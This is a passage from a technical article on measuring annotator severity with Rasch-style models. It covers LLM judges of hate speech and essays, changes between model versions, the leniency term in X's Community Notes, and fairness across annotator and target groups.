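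All nine models were more lenient than the median human annotator, meaning on this scale that they flagged hate more readily. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. If an annotator with a severity of zero would flag a comment half the time, GPT-5.4 would flag it 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 78% of the time. GPT-5.4's difference from that annotator is small compared with the differences between people.

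The models mostly agreed with people about which comments were worse. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the scale from the models' answers alone, using 5,990 comments, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. Much of the difference between models and people is therefore in their thresholds, which a severity input can represent.

Across 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. More capable models tended to flag less, which put them closer to the human median. But capability accounts for only about 27% of the variance in severity, too little to replace measuring a model's severity directly. Many of the models are also versions of one another, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated models would. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several possible causes of the correlation,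 including changes in training over time and better judgment of nuance.

#### Questions, prompts and target groups

Sachdeva and Boudol then estimated the extra term *d* for each model on each question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All the models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally more severe than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, 65% of people but only 22% of the models said that an obscene comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising. This appears to be the comment that Anna let pass. The researchers think the models interpret the more extreme questions literally but apply the general hate speech label to almost any negative remark about an identity group.

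Severity also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, most models became more severe. The change was significant for the four least capable models and reached 0.61 logits for GPT-OSS 120B. Asking each question separately lowered the severity of MiniMax M2.5 from −0.40 to −1.03. A severity estimate therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt.

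Severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant, although this test used the larger set of comments and so could detect smaller effects. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models were generally less ready than predicted to flag comments about gay people. The more capable models tended to flag comments about Black people less than expected, while the less capable ones flagged them more.

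These terms measure differences from the human crowd, whose labels determined the positions of the comments. If people rated comments about one group too leniently or too severely, an unbiased model would appear to have the opposite bias. The results show that one severity per model is not enough, but they do not show whether the people or the models were closer to the truth.

### Essay marks and new model versions

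*LLM Judges as Raters* shows how much severity can change when a developer releases a new version of a model. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks ranged from 30 points above the existing human marks for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet all twelve models correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift in marks does not affect correlation.

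The audit included five pairs of older and newer models. A positive number means that the newer model gave higher marks and was therefore more lenient:

| Older and newer model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. On the audit's Rasch scale, severity rose from 0.71 logits for Sonnet 4.5 to 2.34 for Sonnet 4.6. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken the increase for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

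Marking the same essays with both versions reveals such changes. With 20 essays, this test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. Adjusting each version to match human marks on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, leaving a typical error of about 7 points.

A constant adjustment reduced the root mean squared error, averaged over the models, from 191 to 160 points, but most of the error remained. Some of the remaining error may come from severity that depends on the quality of the essay. On two of four sets of English essays, the models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. On a third set there was no such pattern, and on the fourth it was reversed. The audit used one person's marks to group the essays and another's to measure the models' errors, so that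 noise in the human marks would not create the pattern.

Severity does not carry over from one task to another. Claude Opus 4.6 was lenient on the hatefulness scale, at −0.49 logits, but severe on the Brazilian essays, which it marked 147 points lower than people did. Lenient here means that it rated comments as more hateful, so in everyday terms it was harsh on both tasks.

### Training on human and model labels together

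Zhang and Esposito conclude that "a judge version is a rater", so each version of a language model should count as a separate annotator. The same applies when a training set mixes human and model labels. Suppose one version, with a severity of −1, labels comments about football, and the next version, with a severity of 0.6, labels comments about politics. If the researcher treats them as one annotator with a severity of −0.2, the football comments will look 0.8 logits too hateful and the political ones 0.8 logits too mild. The network may then learn a false difference of 1.6 logits between the topics.

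To prevent this, each version needs its own severity estimate, made with the prompt the project will use. The easiest way is to have every version label the same reference comments, which people have also labelled. With yes-or-no answers to 70 borderline comments, the standard error would be about 0.24 logits, and further questions would reduce it. The researcher should do this while the model is still available. Claude Sonnet 4 became inaccessible during the essay audit, after marking the Portuguese essays but before marking the English ones.

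What a severity of zero means depends on which annotators are in the pool, so the severities of the human annotators alone should average zero if the network is meant to reproduce an average person's judgment.

A single number per version would still leave its differential severity uncorrected. This is a bigger problem with a language model than with a person, because one version can label an entire dataset. The peculiarities of thousands of people partly cancel out, but if a model is too severe about dehumanisation, that affects all its labels for that question. Separate severities for each question would help, as would keeping some human labels for every type of comment. Neither Sachdeva and Boudol nor the essay audit trained a network on mixed labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

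### Community Notes on X

The social network X uses a leniency term in a system that millions of people see. Volunteers called contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the underlying model when the company was still called Twitter. It counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as

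predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ is the overall tendency of contributors to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the user intercept, which measures one contributor's leniency. It has the opposite sign to α.
- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the contributor and the note, as positions on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

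For example, suppose μ is 0.17, the note intercept is 0.40, and the contributor and the note have opposing viewpoints with a product of −0.20. The model predicts a rating of 0.57 from a contributor with a leniency of 0.20 and 0.17 from one with a leniency of −0.20, even though the note intercept is the same.

A note counts as helpful if its intercept is 0.40 or above, as not helpful if it is −0.08 or below, and as needing more ratings if it is in between. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (November 2026) gives the same thresholds for the core model. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) list a further condition, that the note's viewpoint must be between −0.5 and 0.5. X's full system has components beyond this core model.

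Using only the note intercept amounts to choosing a reference annotator with average leniency and a neutral viewpoint. The model also includes a form of differential severity, since a contributor's total leniency towards a note is *i*ᵤ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ. Unlike the networks in earlier sections, it does not take the text as input, so it cannot score a note that nobody has rated.

The program fits the model by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for the intercepts as for the viewpoints, so the program explains ratings by viewpoint where it can. A note therefore needs support from contributors with different viewpoints to get a high intercept. But the penalty applies to the user intercepts too, so the model probably corrects too little for leniency.

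#### What the evaluations show about leniency

Wojcik and colleagues tested the whole algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that at least 84% of raters rated helpful, the reduction was 22%. The company used this survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey with other notes, the reduction was 26%. Neither survey included a version of the model without the leniency term, so the advantage over simple voting could come entirely from the viewpoint factors.

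Truong and colleagues studied leniency more directly by running X's published code on simulated ratings. Their main simulations had 20,000 notes and 10,750 contributors, with about as many ratings per note as in the real data. As honest contributors varied more in leniency, the share of helpful notes that the algorithm withheld rose to more than 80%. The leniency term therefore did not fully correct for these differences, but the simulation doesn't show how the algorithm would have performed without it.

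The notes that did appear in these simulations were more often helpful, which suggests that the main problem was the fixed threshold rather than the ranking. When leniency varies widely, many contributors rate almost every note helpful or almost none, so even an excellent note averages only slightly higher than other notes. Its estimated intercept may then fall below the 0.40 threshold. A model on the logit scale would handle such contributors better, because it does not assume that a note's quality changes everyone's rating by the same amount.

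#### Changes in contributors' behaviour

Contributors may also change how they rate. In September 2022, the platform began basing the right to write notes partly on whether a contributor's ratings matched the notes' final status. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared the three months before the change with the three months after. The model's mean squared error in predicting the following week's ratings rose by 76%, from 0.093 to 0.163. Contributors with minority viewpoints also moved closer to the majority, which is consistent with trying to anticipate the result.

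This is evidence that estimates from past ratings can become outdated, but it does not isolate a change in leniency, because the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. The model's error for the current week also more than doubled, so it had become worse at describing current ratings as well as predicting future ones.

Showing a note to the public can affect its ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2% of 43,782 displayed notes later lost their helpful status. After a note appeared, contributors with viewpoints similar to its writer's rated it more favorably, while those with opposing viewpoints rated it more negatively. A general change in leniency would have moved both groups in the same direction. Some notes would probably have lost their status anyway, because a note with few ratings can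 pass the threshold by luck and fall below it as more arrive.

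## Fairness: audits of annotators and of the people they label

When annotators' severity changes with the group an item concerns, errors in the labels affect some people more than others. A network that misses abuse of one group leaves its members exposed, and one that flags their harmless comments silences them. Auditors of labelled data ask at least three different questions about this:

- Does the network label comments about Muslims, for example, as accurately as comments about Christians?
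- If the few annotators who belong to a minority see abuse where most others don't, does their judgment survive in the learned label?
- Would a comment have received the same label if other people from the pool had judged it?

A severity input addresses the last question directly. If one comment happens to go to lenient annotators and another to severe ones, the input corrects for the difference in severity, to the extent that the severity estimates are accurate.

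A severity input makes accuracy more equal across groups only if severe or lenient annotators labelled an unusual share of the comments about some group. For example, if a company sends all comments about Muslims to an unusually severe team, a text-only network will miss more abuse of Muslims, and a severity input could correct this. If the company assigns comments at random, the input will equalise accuracy very little.

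A model that takes annotator severity as an input can preserve minority annotators' judgments if they differ from the rest by a constant shift, because the user can choose the minority's severity at prediction time. If they differ only about certain comments, one severity per person can't represent the difference.

### An annotator who is severe about one group

Suppose an annotator has a severity of 0 on most comments and 2 on comments about one group, which make up a tenth of their work. Their overall severity is then about

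0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

(If every comment were borderline, a fitted Rasch model would give a severity of about 0.15 instead of 0.2, because the logistic curve flattens.) An average annotator flags a borderline comment about the group 50% of the time. Given a severity of 0.2, the network predicts that this annotator will flag it 45% of the time, but they flag it only 12% of the time. The network can fit the missing flags only by rating the comment as less hateful. The severity input therefore removes only a tenth of the bias against recognising abuse of that group, leaving about 1.8 logits. It also makes the other nine tenths of the comments they label look slightly too hateful, because the network treats the annotator as 0.2 logits too severe on those comments.

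The effect on the learned label depends on how many annotators share the habit. If one in five does, the pool flags the borderline comment 42% of the time instead of 50%. If everyone does, their severities still average zero, and the model attributes the full two-logit shift to the comments' positions.

A model could capture an annotator's habit of rating comments about one group differently by estimating a separate severity for those comments. But annotators in the Berkeley release labelled 17 comments on average. If a tenth of those were about the group, the average annotator would have labelled fewer than two, which is too few to estimate a separate severity reliably.

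Assigning comments by identity can cause the opposite error. A company might ask members of a group to label comments about it because they understand the abuse better. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) that such annotators can give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen ones. Suppose they are two logits more lenient than other people about these comments, meaning that they flag more, but average about everything else. If they label only these comments, their estimated severity is −2. Setting the network's severity input to 0 then removes the sensitivity the company recruited them for.

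### Race of the annotator and race of the target

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, tested whether severity in the Berkeley corpus depends on whether a comment targets the annotator's own group. They use "sensitivity" for severity with the sign reversed, so a more sensitive annotator flags more. They avoid "bias" because it suggests that a true label exists.

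The researchers began with a comment abusing a Black woman that more than 50 annotators had rated. Black annotators rated it more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than white annotators, and were more likely to call it hate speech, but the two groups agreed about how violent it was. Most comments had too few annotators for such a comparison, so the researchers used three versions of the Rasch model to study the rest of the dataset.

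#### Separate severities

First, they fitted one model to 19,686 reviews of comments targeting Black people and another to 7,333 reviews of comments targeting white people. The difficulties of the questions were the same in both. Each annotator who had labelled both kinds of comment received two severities, and the researchers defined the annotator's lean as

lean = severity on white-targeting comments − severity on Black-targeting comments.

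A positive lean means the annotator flags comments targeting Black people more readily. Among 4,276 annotators, the median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators. A lean of 0.35 makes the odds of a higher rating 1.42 times as large when the target is Black, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. A lean of −0.03 makes the odds 0.97 times as large.

The difference between the medians is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00013), but it is small compared with the spread within each group, where leans ranged over several logits. Much of that spread must be estimation error, because the 7,333 reviews of comments targeting white people average at most 1.7 per annotator.

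White annotators' median lean was almost zero, but it would have been near zero even if they had judged the two kinds of comment by different standards, because researchers usually set the average severity to zero in each fit and most of the annotators were white. The comparison shows how far the two groups differ, but not which is closer to a correct judgment.

Annotators' lean also varied with their political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not significantly with income or education. Liberals, for example, were more sensitive than conservatives to comments targeting Black people. These traits correlated only weakly with being Black, so they are probably not just proxies for race.

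#### Adjustments for individuals and groups

In the second version, each annotator had one general severity plus an adjustment for each target group. The results agreed with those of the first version, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two measures of lean. Most of the adjustments were not significant. Among those with p-values below 0.1, white annotators were much less sensitive to comments targeting Black people, and Black annotators were less sensitive to comments targeting white people. This threshold is loose, because even if there were no real differences, about 430 of the 4,276 annotators would fall below it for each target group. But with so few comments per person, the test would also miss many real differences.

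The third version used 55,603 reviews and eight racial categories to estimate one adjustment for each combination of annotator group and target group. Most of the 64 adjustments were small and not significant. Annotators in most groups were more sensitive to comments about their own group, and this effect was significant for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. It was not significant for Latinx annotators, although they had labelled many relevant comments.

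All three versions therefore point to a real but modest average difference. A severity adjustment for each pair of groups would correct this average difference, but not the larger differences between individuals. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest adding such adjustments to the severity input of Kennedy and colleagues' network, but leave this to future work.

#### A reanalysis with a different outcome

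Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, asked whether the wording that predicts higher hatefulness ratings differs between white annotators and annotators of colour. They took 44,813 reviews of comments targeting people of colour and turned each comment into 62 numbers describing its meaning. They then predicted the comment's hatefulness score from these numbers, the annotator's race and the interaction between the two.

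The interaction between the text and the annotator's race explained 1.9% of the variance left after accounting for each alone. Explicit violence and comparisons to disease were more strongly associated with high scores from white annotators. For annotators of colour, the association was stronger for material that depends on context, such as quarrels in Spanish within a community. The interaction was still significant when the researchers used a different language model, but the themes changed considerably.

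The outcome is the severity-corrected score, which combines the answers of everyone who labelled the comment. A white annotator and a Black annotator of the same comment therefore have the same score, which makes it a poor measure of what each of them thought. The comments white annotators labelled scored 0.04 logits higher on average, but this may only reflect which comments they received. The analysis also treats all reviews as independent, although some of the reference comments appear hundreds of times with the same text and score, so the results look more certain than they are. Repeating the analysis with each annotator's own answers would be a better test.

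### Other identities and other differences

Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied many more identities in the same corpus, using only the question about whether a comment is hate speech. They compared each group's labels with everyone else's labels on the same comments. On comments about the annotators' own group, the labels differed significantly in 16 of 29 comparisons, with ten groups flagging more often and six less often. Most differences were mild. Typically, when a group's label differed from other annotators' labels, it differed in the group's usual direction (higher or lower) at most five times out of eight.

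Across all combinations of annotator and target group, 900 of 1,950 comparisons were significant. Giorgi and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests but used a significance threshold of 0.1. Some of the differences reflect ordinary severity, which a severity input can account for. For example, younger annotators generally flagged less and older ones more, across many kinds of target. Transgender women were especially likely to flag comments about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, but they also flagged more in general. The study did not adjust for general severity, so its results don't show how much of the difference was specific to those targets. About 1% of the corpus's annotators identified as transgender, so a few unusual individuals could also have had a large effect.

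The researchers also asked a language model called Solar to label each comment as a person with the real annotator's characteristics. With these labels, only 65 of the 1,950 comparisons were significant. Where both the model and people showed a difference, the model's differences were essentially unrelated to people's in direction and strength (a correlation of −0.1). Asking a language model to play a member of a minority is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting one.

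#### Two views of racism among similar people

Annotators with similar backgrounds can also differ in more than severity. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, had ten people label the same 3,000 Italian comments about immigration as racist or not. The number of comments each person labelled racist ranged from 379 to 1,575. The paper's model gives each annotator a threshold, which works like severity, and a slope for how closely their labels follow a scale of racism. It also allows different annotators to use different scales.

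It sorted the annotators into groups of six and four, and gave every comment a separate position on each group's scale. Cucco and colleagues call these positions "severity scores", but they measure how racist a group finds the comment, not how strict an annotator is. The two scales had a correlation of 0.60. The groups agreed about most comments, and the ones they disagreed about often mixed political opinion with implied hostility.

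Both groups contained severe and lenient annotators. For instance, two members of the larger group had the same slope, but one needed a comment to be 1.4 standard deviations above average before flagging it half the time, while the other's threshold was close to the average. A severity input could represent the difference between these two people but not the difference between the groups, because the groups rank some comments differently.

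The published model comparison tests whether the scales should be correlated, not whether two scales are better than one, although the method could have chosen a single scale. With only ten annotators, the exact grouping may not carry over to other crowds. Still, these annotators differed despite having similar social backgrounds, which is a reason not to rely on demographics to find every difference in perspective.

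### Whose average?

Setting the severity to zero makes the average annotator the standard. Sachdeva and colleagues report that over 80% of annotators in the Berkeley corpus identified as White, and about 90% of those identified only as White. Critics can therefore object that correcting everyone to the pool's average enforces the majority's view of abuse directed at minorities. Presenting that view as a neutral measurement may also make the problem harder to notice than ordinary disagreement would.

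The usual reply is that a severity of zero is only a default, and that the user can choose another value, give minority annotators more weight, or estimate severity separately for each group. These options have very different effects.

Suppose one annotator in five belongs to a certain group. Members are one logit more severe than everyone else on comments about the group, and equally severe on other comments. For example, members would flag a certain comment about the group 73% of the time and other annotators would flag it 50% of the time, while everyone would flag a certain unrelated comment 50% of the time. If comments about the group are rare, members and non-members will have nearly the same estimated severity, so the network can't use that input to distinguish their labels.

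| Method | Comment about the group | Unrelated comment |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Severity −0.8 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Severity 0, members' labels weighted four times | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Separate severity for members on comments about the group | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Raising the severity input makes the model label a comment about a group as the group's members would, but only by making it flag more comments of every kind. Adjusting severity cannot restore a judgment that applies only to some comments.

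Giving each member's labels four times the weight makes the two sides count equally. The network's output then moves halfway towards the members' view. The weighting also makes the estimates noisier. With 20 labels from members and 80 from others, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 64 labels. The weights have to apply to the training labels, because using them only to set the zero point of the severity scale leaves the ranking unchanged.

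A separate severity works in this example, but it requires knowing which group each comment targets. Annotators in the Berkeley corpus agreed fairly well about whether a comment targeted a race (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67), but much less about whether it targeted an age group (0.34). The researcher also needs the annotators' demographic details and enough labels for each combination of groups. Even then, the adjustment describes the average member of a group, and members vary widely in the real data.

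A model trained only on one group's labels won't necessarily represent that group well. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained separate models on different groups' judgments about fairness and found no clear tendency for models to perform best on the group whose labels they were trained on. The models matched the judgments of some groups, including women and white people, better than those of other groups, possibly regardless of whose labels they were trained on.

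#### Choosing a standard

The labels do not determine whose severity should count as zero. If Black annotators flag more abuse of Black people than white annotators do, the Rasch model fits equally well whether Black annotators flag too much or white annotators flag too little.

Sachdeva and colleagues argue that majority annotators should move towards the minority's sensitivity, because they lack the minority's experience of such abuse. They propose interventions with majority annotators where needed, so that minority annotators don't have to label all the abuse aimed at their own group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) similarly argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because it affects them most and they are likely to have relevant experience.

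Applied evenly, this argument would also favour white annotators' greater sensitivity to comments about white people. Sachdeva and colleagues reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy, so their standard depends on both membership of the targeted group and an ethical judgment about power and harm. A user can accept that judgment but cannot derive it from severity estimates.

Flagging more isn't always fairer to a minority either. People outside a group may mistake a slur for abuse when its members are using it affectionately. Fleisig and colleagues also cite research in which annotators were less likely to find a text in African-American English offensive when told it was in that dialect. In such cases, the comment's writer is the one at risk, and flagging more would remove more harmless speech.

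### Predicting what the targeted group would say

Fleisig and colleagues built a system that rates how offensive a comment is by the judgment of the group it targets. One language model identifies the group that the comment might harm. Another uses the comment and a description of an annotator to predict that person's rating, from 0 for not offensive to 4 for very offensive. The description covers the annotator's demographics, use of online media, experience of toxic content and opinion on whether such content is a problem. The system then averages the predicted ratings of the annotators who belong to the identified group.

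The data had five ratings per comment and about 20 comments per annotator. For ratings by members of the targeted group, the errors were:

| Quantity predicted | Text-only baseline | With demographics and survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Average rating, where members found the comment offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The error fell by about a sixth in the last row, which matters most for detecting abuse. The system also predicted disagreement among group members more accurately, which could help moderators find comments that need more human judgment.

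The experiment had no severity input, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from general leniency and how much from views specific to the group. The most useful single fact the researchers tested about an annotator was whether the person considered toxic posts a problem. This may partly measure general leniency, since people who worry about toxic posts might flag more posts of every kind.

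The descriptions may also have identified individuals. Fewer than 9% of the distinct descriptions belonged to more than one annotator, and most test annotators had probably contributed training labels too. Orlikowski and colleagues found that a model can use a rare combination of traits to identify an annotator. Identifiers alone raised the error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.92, but this may be because the language model could make little use of an arbitrary code.

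Another weak point is identifying the targeted group, because an error there makes the system predict the views of the wrong people. In 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system identified exactly the right groups in 58% and at least one right group in 81%.

Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if its members all agreed, and against using predictions instead of recruiting those members. They recommend using the system to find comments on which the majority may be wrong, then collecting more labels from the people concerned or letting them decide.

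### Error rates with and without annotator information

None of these studies compares a classifier's error rates for different target groups with and without a severity input. The nearest comparison is between posts that annotators agreed on and posts they disputed. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain, a dataset whose labels distinguish hateful posts from merely offensive ones. The version trained on majority votes was right on about 80% of the agreed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. A version with a separate output for each annotator widened this gap from 22 to 28 percentage points.

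Richer information about annotators therefore doesn't automatically help with contested posts. But separate outputs have far more parameters than a severity input, and the label counted as correct for a disputed post presumably comes from a divided vote, so a model that correctly represents the minority's view would be marked wrong. The version with separate outputs was also less confident in its mistakes on the boundary between hateful and offensive posts (0.50 compared with 0.71), which would make them easier for a moderator to notice.

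#### Fair aggregation

Another approach changes how annotators' labels are combined. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, call fairness in crowdsourced aggregation largely unexplored. They measure unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of positive labels in two groups:

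gap = | P( label = 1 | group A ) − P( label = 1 | group B ) |

Majority voting can widen this gap. Suppose comments about two groups are equally hateful, but every annotator has a 60% chance of flagging any comment about group A and a 40% chance for group B. The gap is 20 percentage points for each annotator. With five independent annotators per comment, the majority flags 68% of comments about A and 32% about B, a gap of 37 points. With 25 annotators, the gap is 69 points. More annotators make the vote more consistent, so their shared bias determines more of the labels.

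If enough annotators are reliable for both groups, the gap approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows. Singer and colleagues prove this for majority voting and for a method that weights annotators by their accuracy. For other cases, they propose an algorithm that uses a different threshold for each group to keep the gap below a set limit. If the groups are the same size, the algorithm might flag comments about A when the estimated probability exceeds 0.6 and comments about B when it exceeds 0.4.

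Adjusting thresholds to equalize flagging rates requires no true labels, which is useful with crowd data, but it does not guarantee equal accuracy across groups. If 30% of comments about group A and 10% of comments about group B are abusive, perfectly accurate labels will produce flagging rates 20 percentage points apart. Closing that gap would mean leaving some abuse of A unflagged, flagging harmless comments about B, or both. The adjustment also leaves the ranking of comments within each group unchanged, so it cannot restore a minority judgment about which comments are worse.

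#### What a direct test would need

To test this directly, researchers would train the same network on the Berkeley labels with real severities, with severities shuffled between annotators, and with none. For each target group, they would count how often each network missed abuse and how often it flagged harmless comments. The reference labels should come from large panels that include many members of the targeted group, and the researchers should report results for members and non-members separately.

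Because the Berkeley researchers assigned comments at random, the severity input would probably have little effect on the differences between groups. A second test, in which severe annotators supply most of the training labels about one group, would show whether the input can correct the kind of imbalance it is designed for. The 70 reference comments could provide some of the necessary panels, but divided among all the target groups, they are too few to estimate error rates with any precision, so the researchers would have to collect new labels.
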